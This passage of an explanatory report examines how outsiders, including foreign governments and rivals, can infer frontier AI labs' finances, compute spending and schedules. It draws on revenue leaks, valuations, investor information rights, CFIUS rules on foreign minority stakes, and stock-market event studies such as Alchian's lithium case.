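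OpenAI's leaked revenue forecasts have been more accurate. In September 2024 the New York Times reported on investor documents that forecast $11.6 billion of revenue for 2025, and OpenAI reportedly took in $13.1 billion. Its spending forecasts have changed far more. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion of cash through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. A year later the Financial Times described a private presentation that projected a deficit of $278 billion for 2026–2030. Peterson used that figure to test how early losses affect the revenue OpenAI will eventually need. The two periods differ by a year, but a rival who relied on the 2025 leak would still have badly underestimated OpenAI's plans.

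So far the labs' revenue forecasts have mostly been too low. Although companies have reasons to exaggerate in a pitch, a rival would have done better to believe these forecasts than to dismiss them as boasting.

### Run-rate revenue

A run rate depends first on which period the company scales up to a year. Suppose a lab earns $3 billion in April, $4 billion in May and $5 billion in June. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives $48 billion, while multiplying June's by twelve gives $60 billion. Both figures describe the same business fairly. Stanciuc (2026) found in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* that Anthropic's figures have been fairly consistent, since four times its second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it announced in May.

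Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $30, the lab can report $100 (gross) or $70 (net). Anthropic reports the gross figure.

This difference explains a large error in reports of OpenAI's revenue. In September 2026 news outlets put its run rate at $70 billion. In October Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that someone had adjusted that figure upward to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. On OpenAI's usual method it was about $50 billion. There was already reason to doubt the higher figure, because the run rate reported in August was just over $40 billion, and a rise to $70 billion in a month or so would have been extraordinary.

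The correction was itself informative. If $P$ is what customers spend through partners each year, and $s$ is the share of it that OpenAI counts under the net method, then

$$P = \frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{1-s}$$

So customers were spending at least $20 billion a year on OpenAI's models through other companies, and $40 billion if OpenAI counts half. The gross figure is the better guide to how widely people use the models, and the net figure to what OpenAI can spend. A foreign analyst who took the $70 billion as OpenAI's own income would have overestimated that income by $20 billion a year, enough to rent about 760,000 H100s around the clock at $3 an hour.

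### Working backwards from a valuation

A private company's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. Anthropic sold about 6.7% of its shares for $65 billion in May 2026, which gives a valuation of $965 billion. This method tends to overstate what the whole company is worth, because new investors usually get preferred shares with extra protections. A common protection lets them take their money back before other shareholders if someone buys the company. If Anthropic had later sold for $500 billion, a 6.7% stake would have been worth about $34 billion, but holders with that protection could have taken the full $65 billion. Some investors also sell chips or computing to the lab and can profit from those sales even if they overpay for the shares.

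Rolfes calculated what Anthropic would have to earn to justify the $965 billion. His method depends on free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs, taxes and capital spending. If that grows at a steady rate after 2030, and one ignores the smaller sums before then, the amount needed in 2030 is

$$F = \frac{V \times (r-g) \times (1+r)^n}{1+g}$$

where $V$ is the valuation, $r$ the annual return that investors require, $g$ the growth rate after 2030 and $n$ the number of years until then. Rolfes assumed a return of 12% and growth of 3%. Over four years the formula gives $133 billion, within his range of $120–135 billion. He expected 30% to 35% of revenue to become free cash flow, so Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, at least seven times its level in mid-2026.

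The table takes the middle of his margin range and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (12% return, 32.5% margin) | $133 billion | $408 billion |
| Investors accept a 10% return | $96 billion | $295 billion |
| Investors want a 15% return | $197 billion | $605 billion |
| Cash margin is 17.5% | $133 billion | $758 billion |

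The 17.5% margin is the midpoint of Rolfes's pessimistic case, in which Anthropic's value falls by 70% to 81%. He also assumes much lower revenue in that case. A drop in the margin from 32.5% to 17.5% would by itself cut the value by 46%.

Peterson did a similar calculation over ten years and got an even wider range. To support the $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need about $1.47 trillion of revenue in the tenth year assuming a 15% return and a 25% margin, or $386 billion assuming a 10% return and a 40% margin. About three-quarters of the value in his main case comes from cash that Anthropic would earn after the tenth year. Doubling the starting revenue lowers the tenth-year requirement by only 2% to 3%.

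An outsider can't work out investors' forecasts from Anthropic's valuation. It shows only that they expected the company to become one of the largest businesses in the world, or at least expected to sell their shares to someone who believed it would. A competitor could learn their margin and growth assumptions only from a leak of the documents they saw.

### A technical lead, cheap money or enthusiasm

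Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold in eight months, and Peterson's list of its funding rounds suggests a more ordinary explanation than a private breakthrough. A foreign government might still read such a jump in a lab's valuation as a sign that investors had seen something impressive in private.

| Round | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
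| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | at most 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | at most 20.5 |

Revenue rose faster than the valuation, so investors paid less per dollar of sales in each round. They may also have learned about stronger unreleased models, but revenue growth alone could explain the higher valuations. Sales reflect the quality of models that rivals can already buy and test.

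A valuation can also rise a lot when investors accept a lower return. In the formula above, if they accept a 10% return instead of 12% and expect the same cash flows, Anthropic's value rises by 38%, from $965 billion to about $1.33 trillion. A 38% increase in expected cash flows would have the same effect.

Comparing labs' valuations helps account for low interest rates and general enthusiasm for AI, which should raise them all at once, but differences in accounting and timing make the comparison unreliable. OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion was 35.5 times its run-rate revenue, against about 20.5 for Anthropic in May. An analyst could read that gap as a sign that investors thought OpenAI had better unreleased technology, but OpenAI counted partner sales net and Anthropic counted them gross. If gross counting added the same 40% to OpenAI's revenue in March as it did in September,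 OpenAI's ratio would fall to about 25, removing most of the difference. SoftBank also agreed to its part of the OpenAI round on February 27, a month before OpenAI announced the total, so the March valuation partly reflects what an investor knew in February.

It is even harder to tell how much of a valuation reflects enthusiasm. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that Anthropic would need annual profits of $59–79 billion to be worth $2 trillion at the average price-to-earnings ratios of Nasdaq 100 companies. Investors were already discussing that price. Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no revenue, was valued at $32 billion. Its investors were presumably paying for its founders and their ideas, but a high price doesn't show whether the ideas work.

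There is also reason to doubt that a technical lead explains much of these prices. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) has a half-life of six to twelve months. Even at twelve months, only a sixteenth of today's lead would remain after four years, and most of the value in these calculations comes after that. Investors must be counting on loyal customers, low costs or a continuing ability to produce good models, unless they believe that AI will soon do most AI research and that a small lead will therefore grow. In that case, their valuation could depend heavily on the lead, though it could also be mistaken.

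A rival can learn more from a valuation about a lab's spending power than about its technology. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. At its February valuation, it would have had to give up about 15% of the company to raise that much, more than twice the share it actually gave up. At Epoch AI's standard cost, $65 billion is enough to build and equip 1.7 gigawatts of data centres, whether or not the investors were right about Anthropic's technology.

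## What shareholders may demand, and the limits on foreign ones

Most of a fund's rights as a shareholder in a private lab come from the contract it signed when it invested. If the fund is foreign, US law may discourage the lab from granting some of these rights.

### The standard contract

Lawyers for US start-ups usually begin with a template from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). A lab with many eager investors can negotiate different terms, so the template is only a guide to what investors expect. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) gives the most information to "major investors", who hold more than a negotiated number of shares.

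| Document | When it is due | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual accounts | within 180 days of year-end | the past year |
| Quarterly accounts | within 45 days | the past quarter |
| List of share classes and numbers | within 45 days of each quarter | who could own what |
| Monthly accounts (optional) | within 30 days | the past month |
| Annual budget and business plan | once the board approves it | the coming year, month by month |

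A rival would probably want the budget most, because it shows what the company plans to spend. Listed companies don't publish their budgets. Smaller investors get only the share counts, on request, so that they can work out what fraction of the company they own.

Major investors may also visit the company, examine its books and question its officers. But the company may withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential, which covers nearly everything a competitor would care about.

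A board seat gives an investor much more information. In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), a Delaware court held that when a director serves as a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Some investors instead get an observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. Under the template, an observer receives the same notices, minutes and papers as the directors. The company can exclude the observer from part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or because the investor has a conflict of interest, but this protects the papers only if someone notices the problem before they are sent.

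Microsoft took an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and gave it up the following July. Microsoft's commercial contract gave it far more access than the seat did, and far more than any ordinary shareholder has by right. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models through 2032 and its confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest.

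Investors who receive information under the template must keep it confidential, but they may share it with their lawyers and accountants, with a possible buyer of their shares who promises secrecy, and with the partners in their own fund. Optional wording also allows sharing with people who are thinking of joining the fund. The standard text does not specifically ban disclosure to competitors, but a drafting note suggests that companies consider adding a ban.

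These rights end when the company goes public. If Anthropic's large investors had the standard terms, they lost the right to see its private accounts and budgets in November 2026 and now get the same information as everyone else.

### Inspecting the books under Delaware law

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation such as Anthropic also have a right to inspect its records under section 220 of the state's corporation law. They need a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating suspected wrongdoing.

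This right used to be fairly broad. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court ordered Palantir, then a private data-analysis company, to give the investment firm KT4 some of its executives' emails, because Palantir had conducted relevant business by email. Palantir had to hand them over even though it had separately sued the investor behind KT4, alleging that he had used his position to obtain trade secrets and had tried to patent the company's ideas. He denied the allegations.

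In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. They can now normally get only a fixed list of formal records, including the board's minutes, the papers the board used for its decisions and three years of annual accounts. They must describe what they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to their purpose. The company can redact anything unrelated to that purpose and impose confidentiality restrictions. Shareholders usually cannot get emails unless the company failed to keep proper minutes or accounts, or they show a compelling need by clear and convincing evidence.

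Board papers could still reveal what went wrong with a model, for example if they explain why a lab's directors approved a delay to a training run. A shareholder with a credible suspicion of mismanagement could ask for them. But the shareholder would have to fight for them in court, and anyone using this route to spy would find it slow and hard to conceal.

The template closes even this route by having investors waive their section 220 rights until the company lists. Law firms disagree with the NVCA about how realistic that is. Stradley's *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights* says the firm's lawyers don't typically see investors agree to the waiver. A frontier lab can probably insist on it more easily than most start-ups.

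### Investors who also back rivals

The template allows a company to withhold accounts from a competitor. Its definition of "competitor" leaves out any financial firm that owns less than 20% of each competing company and can't appoint a director there. NVCA notes that most large venture funds expect the contract to exempt them by name as well.

At the valuations of frontier AI companies, the 20% limit excludes almost no investors. In February 2026, SoftBank expected to own about 13% of OpenAI after investing $64.6 billion. Under the standard wording, SoftBank could also become a major investor in Anthropic and receive Anthropic's monthly budget if it counted as a financial firm.

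OpenAI has applied a stricter rule. Press reports said it had asked investors in its 2024 round not to fund rivals. According to TechCrunch, Altman denied under oath in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that there was a general ban. He acknowledged that OpenAI had told investors with continuing access to confidential information that they would lose that access "if they made non-passive investments" in competitors. He called this standard industry practice.

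Much depends on what counts as "non-passive". A fund clearly qualifies if it joins a rival's board or advises it on strategy, but presumably not if it only buys shares, even if it also receives the rival's accounts. An investor could therefore hold passive stakes in several labs and compare their spending. It could help one of them without sharing any documents, for example by asking why that lab spends twice as much on compute per researcher as "others in the sector".

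Several investors have backed rival AI developers. Sequoia, an American venture firm, and MGX, an investment company owned by interests in Abu Dhabi, have each invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has also invested in all three and sells them chips.

### Who the foreign holders are

Foreign investors have supplied a substantial part of the labs' money, but the size of their stakes is mostly secret. A US prospectus must name holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and none of Anthropic's venture investors had that much, according to Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026). At the offering price, a holder could have owned shares worth tens of billions of dollars and stayed below 5%.

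| Holder | Lab | Investment | Known size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | 2024–2026 | about 13%, as SoftBank forecast in February 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic | from 2024 in the first two, 2026 in Anthropic | not published |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | March 2024 | about $500 million, then roughly 3% |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI and Anthropic | from 2024 and 2025 | not published |
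| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | from 2025 | not published |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | 2026 | not published |
| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | from 2024 | hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | early 2026 | $3 billion |
| Samsung and SK hynix (South Korea) | Anthropic | May 2026 | not published |

None of these holders has a publicly known board seat at the lab, and their information rights are private. GIC was one of six firms that led Anthropic's May 2026 round, and MGX and Temasek were among the other significant investors. Anthropic described Samsung and SK hynix, which both make memory chips, as strategic infrastructure partners in its announcement. A supplier can learn a customer's hardware plans from its orders, even without shareholder rights.

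Stakes in xAI became stakes in SpaceX when SpaceX bought the lab in February 2026. Humain had invested $3 billion in xAI at a reported valuation of $230 billion, which gave it about 1.3% of the lab. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so Humain's stake became about 0.25%.

Anthropic has a separate class of shares for its business partners. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the company's filing creates five classes of common stock, of which only Class A is for sale to the public. Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners", have no vote except where the law requires one. They have the same economic rights as Class A shares and generally convert to Class A when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated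 buyer.

Google's stake in Anthropic had already worked much like this. Court documents that the New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of the company, with no votes, board seat or board observer. These terms stop a cloud company or chipmaker from influencing a lab through its shares, but they don't limit what it knows about the lab, because information rights are set by contract and can come with non-voting shares.

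### When the US government can review a minority stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It can impose conditions, and the President can block a deal or order the investor to sell. CFIUS originally reviewed only investments that could give a foreign investor control, but in 2018 Congress extended its powers to some smaller stakes. *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (Federal Register, 2020) sets out the detailed rules.

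For a stake in a lab, the rules come down to five questions:

1. Is the investor foreign? Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the rules on minority stakes. Those from Japan, Singapore and the Gulf are not.

2. Would the investor control the lab? If so, CFIUS can review the deal whatever the lab's business is. Control means the power to decide important matters, and a passive holding of 10% or less doesn't count.

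3. If not, is the lab a "TID U.S. business"? The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the definition, which covers companies that develop critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data on US citizens.

4. Would the investor get any of three things: material nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat (or the right to nominate a director), or a say in certain decisions other than by voting its shares? Under the rule in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, one is enough, and there is no minimum size of stake.

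5. If the answer is yes, must the parties tell CFIUS in advance? Often they needn't, although CFIUS can open a review on its own initiative, even after the deal has closed.

The third question is complicated for an AI lab. eCFR's *Critical technologies*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, lists mostly items under export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to those controls, but in May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A lab may still qualify through encryption or hacking software, some of which is controlled, or because its chatbot stores users' health information. Most large labs probably qualify on some ground.

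How a lab qualifies as a TID business affects whether its training secrets are covered. The definition of "material nonpublic technical information", also on FindLaw, covers only unpublished knowledge about the design, location or operation of critical infrastructure and unpublished information necessary to develop or produce a critical technology. If a lab counts as a TID business only because it holds personal data, and its models aren't under export controls, its best training method may fall outside the definition. The template's ban on giving foreign investors technical information uses the same definition, so it has the same gap. The lab's main protection is then its ordinary right to keep trade secrets from its investors.

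The definition excludes "financial information regarding the performance of an entity". Without that exclusion, a foreign investor could hardly hold shares in a sensitive company, because reading the accounts it needs to value those shares would trigger a review. Congress wanted to let American companies raise money from passive foreign investors without giving those investors access to technology.

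### A 2% stake, with and without an observer

Suppose a fund owned entirely by a Gulf state pays $10 billion for 2% of a private US lab that is a TID business, and gets the right to send an observer to board meetings. The fund doesn't control the lab, but the observer's seat alone makes this a covered investment. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* gives a very similar example, in which a foreign company buys 4% and gets an observer, and the stake is covered.

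The fund may not have to file with CFIUS. One test for mandatory filing covers state-backed investors, but only those acquiring at least 25% of the voting interest. The other, which has some exceptions, applies if the lab develops a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. If either test applied, the parties would have to file at least 30 days before closing. Otherwise they could take the risk of not filing, though a fund spending $10 billion would probably prefer to have CFIUS's approval.

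If the fund has no observer, gets no technical information and has no say in the relevant decisions, its stake is no longer a covered investment. It has still paid $10 billion for 2%, and it can still vote its shares and receive the quarterly accounts and the budget. Drafting notes in the template recommend roughly this arrangement, often in a side letter that removes the foreign investor's observer whatever the main contract says. Crowell's *Venture Capital Financing Update* also describes optional clauses in the template that limit foreign investors' voting and pre-emptive rights.

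The process may soon get easier for foreign investors who file often. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported that the Treasury planned to vet them in advance, which would suit large state funds.

### Foreign money inside American funds

A foreign state can also invest through an American venture fund. In a typical fund, a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply most of the money. Under eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory board without making its indirect stake a covered investment, if certain conditions are met. The general partner must not be foreign and must be the fund's only manager. The foreign partner must not control the fund's investments or be able, on its own, to dismiss the general partner or set its pay. It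 also can't have access to technical information or any other right that would make a direct stake covered.

CFIUS therefore looks at the foreign investors behind a fund if the company's information reaches them. In one example in the filing rules, a fund buys 10% of a company that makes critical technologies and appoints a director, but is exempt from filing. One of the fund's foreign limited partners then receives the company's technical information. That partner's indirect stake is a separate covered investment, and the parties must declare it.

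If the fund had sent the same partner the company's accounts, nothing would have changed.

### How much the accounts can reveal

Financial information can pass through this filter and still be valuable to a foreign government. Suppose the invented lab's budget shows compute costs of $600 million a month until June, $1.5 billion a month from July to September, and $600 million again from October. At $3 an hour, the extra $900 million a month would rent

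$$\frac{900{,}000{,}000}{3 \times 730} \approx 411{,}000$$

Running around the clock for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the H100s could perform about $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ operations. A reader of the budget would suspect that the lab planned a large training run starting in July, and could estimate its maximum size months before it began.

A lab that rents chips for years at a fixed price can move them from research to training without changing its monthly bill, so its spending may jump when a new data centre opens rather than when a training run starts. The lab may also report compute together with other costs. Even so, quarterly accounts come out at most 45 days after the quarter ends. If a lab's capacity triples every year, a 45-day-old capacity figure is only about 13% too low.

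CFIUS's rules on technical information explicitly allow companies to share some news about their schedules with foreign investors. In one of the rules' examples, a company promises to notify a foreign fund when it completes a prototype of a critical technology, and the notice doesn't count as technical information because it gives no technical details. A lab could apparently tell a foreign shareholder on the same basis that it had finished pre-training its next model. The rules were designed to stop investors from learning how to build a technology, and they do little to stop them from learning when it will be ready or how many chips it took.

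### SpaceX and the Leo Group

A lab can apply these rules only to investors it knows about. Its shareholder list may show a fund in California, but that fund's partners may include a Cayman Islands fund whose investors the lab has never heard of.

In late 2021 Leo Group, a Chinese company listed in Shenzhen that makes pumps and sells advertising, told its shareholders that it would put $50 million into an American fund that held SpaceX shares. The news spread quickly, and SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military, objected. The fund's manager, Iqbaljit Kahlon, cancelled Leo's investment, and Leo sued in Delaware.

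SpaceX was worth about $100 billion then, so Leo would have owned about 0.05% of it. Such a small indirect stake could hardly have given Leo any influence. The deal became public because Leo had a duty to inform its own investors. A Chinese company with no listed shares might have invested unnoticed.

In March 2025 ProPublica reported, from testimony and other court records in the lawsuit, that SpaceX had been willing to accept Chinese money if it came through the Cayman Islands or similar offshore centres. That October it reported Kahlon's testimony that some Chinese investors owned SpaceX shares directly. There's no public evidence that any of these investors received technical secrets. Investing through an offshore vehicle isn't illegal, and the rules on minority stakes cover both direct and indirect investments. But offshore vehicles make investors much harder to identify, and CFIUS can't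 ask about investors it doesn't know about.

SpaceX had no frontier lab in 2021. Investors who kept their shares until 2026 now own part of one, without making a new investment that CFIUS could review.

Other labs have tried to control who is on their lists of shareholders. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that it would not recognise sales of its shares made without its consent, including sales through special-purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single investment). This helps OpenAI control who is listed as a shareholder, but not necessarily who is behind each listed name.

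Indirect ownership is often harmless. By June 2026 Anthropic made up 7.3% of the assets of the Schiehallion Fund and 2.6% of those of Scottish Mortgage, two listed British investment trusts, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Anyone able to buy shares in either trust, including a foreign official, could indirectly own a small part of Anthropic, but would have received the trust's published reports and not Anthropic's accounts.

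### Anthropic and money from the Gulf

In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi money on national security grounds. CNBC reported this in March, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company. But Anthropic did not object to every Gulf buyer. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest part of the first sale.

By July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had decided to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. In a memo to staff that WIRED obtained, he wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's state fund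 joined Anthropic's next round that September, and MGX helped lead the following one in February 2026.

Amodei's memo makes a good case against the policy it announced. He worried that an investor who might also fund the next round gains "soft power", even without votes or a board seat, because the company becomes reluctant to refuse its other requests. To guard against this, he planned to take purely financial investments, see how much Anthropic could raise without conceding anything else, and refuse if investors asked for more. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because he thought control over AI's supply chain would give authoritarian governments real power.

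Critics can use MGX to make a second argument, about access to information. Its founding partners were Mubadala and G42, an Emirati technology group that develops AI models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. The term "passive financial investor" describes MGX's rights at a lab, not what its owners could do with the lab's budget if they received it.

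Supporters of accepting foreign investment argue that passive shareholders learn little that helps them build a model. Such shareholders don't get weights or training methods, and they can't tell the lab what to do. A Gulf state that wants frontier AI can do much better by buying chips and hosting data centres. Refusing its money might also leave the money to a less careful competitor, which influenced Amodei's thinking once other labs had accepted Gulf funding.

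The reply is right about methods but weaker on compute and schedule, where a passive investor with standard rights could learn most of what a rival's planners want to know. If MGX had received Anthropic's accounts and budgets from February 2026, it would have started seeing them about eight months before the prospectus, and its special access would have ended in November. OpenAI's investors can keep their access for as long as the company stays private.

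An investor's influence depends on how easily a lab could replace its money. When Amodei wrote the memo in 2025, he had reason to think few investors outside the Gulf could invest enough. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's share sales brought in more than $117 billion. Gulf funds may have bought some of those shares, but the company now needs any single Gulf fund less than it did in 2025.

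## What market prices give away

Unlike the channels described so far, share prices can reveal a secret even when nobody passes on a document or a number. Suppose an engineer at a small chip supplier learns that a lab has secretly doubled its order. If she buys the supplier's shares, or tells a friend who does, the price rises a little. Other traders notice and buy too. Outsiders can then see that somebody expects good news, though not who it is or what they know.

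### Measuring an unusual price move

Shares move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with secrets, mostly because the whole market moves. Economists separate the two with an event study:

$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - (\alpha + \beta \times \text{market return})$$

The part in brackets is the return an analyst would expect on an ordinary day. $\beta$ measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and $\alpha$ is its average return once the market's effect is removed. The analyst estimates both from an earlier, quieter period. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each event.

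Suppose the supplier's shares have an $\alpha$ of zero and a $\beta$ of 1.5. One day the market rises 2% and the shares rise 9%. The expected return was 3%, so the abnormal return is 6%. If daily abnormal returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%, this is a three-standard-deviation rise, and one at least that large would occur by chance about once in 740 days.

An analyst who watches 200 suppliers should expect more than one false alarm a week. Real share prices also jump more often than a normal distribution predicts, which adds to the false alarms. The method works much better for someone who already knows which few shares, or which days, to watch.

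### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s, the economist Armen Alchian and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. The candidates were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and Alchian had a short list of shares in companies that produced them. The group asked Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, but he refused to tell them.

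Alchian looked up the producers of each metal in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had soared, while the others had barely moved. He wrote this up as "The Stock Market Speaks" and circulated it to his colleagues. RAND's head soon called him in and told him, "we've got to suppress this", and no copy is known to survive.

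Alchian was right. On March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll, the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with lithium deuteride as fuel. It released 15 megatons, two and a half times the expected yield, and remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, tried to reconstruct the lost study from the prices printed in the Wall Street Journal.

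| | Metal | Average monthly return, December–February | March 1954 | Whole of 1954 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium Corporation | lithium | 17.0% | 28.2% | 461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | beryllium | 2.3% | −5.4% | 64% |
| American Smelting | thallium | 0.7% | 14.7% | 61% |
| Metal Hydrides | thorium | −4.8% | 19.6% | 62% |
| Dow Jones index | | 1.6% | 3.0% | 43% |

(Newhard gives the Dow's March return as 2.3%, but his own prices imply 3.0%.)

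Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the March 1 test. Newspapers did not report that the explosion had been a hydrogen bomb until March 14, and by then the shares had risen by about a quarter since the test. The shares reached $13.125 on March 23 and ended the year at $28.75.

These prices don't match Alchian's memory. He recalled that the price rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, that he wrote his memorandum in January, and that the price was stable after the test. But the shares ended 1953 slightly lower than they started it, and more than tripled after the test. If he did write it in January, the best evidence he could have had from 1953 was a 46% rise from September's low of $3.50. Perhaps he wrote it in the spring, or guessed well from weaker evidence than he remembered.

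It's also unclear how much of the rise came from the secret. On January 28, 1954, the Wall Street Journal reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones. *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium bombs in 1952. Civilian demand for lithium in greases, ceramics and air conditioning was also growing fast, and Lithium Corporation's profit for the first nine months of 1953 was almost seven times that of a year earlier. A comparison with Foote Mineral, which sold lithium for glass and batteries, might have shown how much of the rise came from civilian demand, but Newhard left that company out.

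One of the four shares had to do best, so Alchian would have had a one-in-four chance of picking lithium even if the prices had contained no information. The evidence is the size of the gap between lithium and the other shares, which was large from January on.

The Soviet Union probably lost nothing when RAND suppressed the paper, since it had tested its own lithium deuteride device in August 1953. The paper would have helped a country that hadn't yet chosen a fuel by showing it where to concentrate its research, though not how to make the bomb work.

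### Share prices and secret coups

A single case can be luck, but Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, tested a similar idea on 22 secret decisions. They used declassified documents to date when the United States or its allies authorised, funded or called off attempts to overthrow the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. Each of those governments had seized, or in Congo threatened, the property of listed companies, which stood to get it back after a coup.

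The economists weighted each company by its exposure, meaning the value of the property at stake divided by the company's market value. After allowing for the market's movement and several other patterns in share returns, they found that a decision in favour of a coup raised the shares of a company whose entire market value was at stake by 9.4% more than expected over four days and 13.4% more over sixteen. The four-day effect was 22.7% in Congo, 16.5% in Guatemala and 7.4% in Iran, and close to zero in Chile and Cuba. Plans to overthrow Fidel Castro had leaked so widely that Kennedy complained Castro only had to read the newspapers, so a secret authorisation may not have been news to traders.

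This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The effect disappeared when the economists shifted the dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction, and similar companies with no property at stake showed no effect. On days when the New York Times had no article naming both the country and its leader, the four-day effect was larger, at 12.5%. Dube and colleagues couldn't identify the traders, but the information had obvious ways to leak. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations, had sat on the board of United Fruit, the main American company in Guatemala.

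A foreign spy could hardly have used these price moves at the time. United Fruit had only 14.8% of its value at stake in Guatemala, so the actual effect on its shares was about

$$0.148 \times 16.5\% \approx 2.4\%$$

over four days. Its shares had a daily standard deviation of 1.16%, or about 2.3% over four days. A rise of 2.4% would therefore happen by chance in roughly one four-day period out of seven. The economists could detect the leak because they knew the dates and could average over many events. An observer at the time had neither advantage.

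### How shares react to new AI models

Studies of AI have mostly measured how markets react once a model is public. These reactions show which shares would move if the news got out early.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also near the frontier but cost much more to use.

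| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

These are raw returns. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the index, its abnormal return was about −14% in the first episode and −1.6% in the second. Investors apparently took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and K3 as a sign that Zhipu and MiniMax had a strong new competitor. Alibaba also develops open models, but it has many other businesses. Taboga doesn't attribute the falls to the models alone. He warns that both periods overlapped with an earnings season, and that the July one also included a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

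DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, four days before the main market reaction began. Traders needed time to work out what a fully public model meant for Nvidia, so a rumour about an unreleased model would probably have moved its share price much less.

A little evidence suggests that share prices move before AI releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* compared shares that usually rise with AI news against shares that don't, around 29 releases by leading labs. The first group did better by 1.09 percentage points over the three days centred on the release, but by only 0.68 points over the release day and the day after. The other 0.4 points or so came the day before. Around 36 releases by other developers, the day-before gap was 0.09 points. Some traders may have known what was coming, but labs also advertise launches in advance, and averages over 29 events are noisy.

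Bond yields, the annual returns buyers earn at current prices, seem to move earlier still. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds around 30 model release dates, in an analysis they updated in July 2026. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside testers sometimes have a model by then, although METR got GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release.

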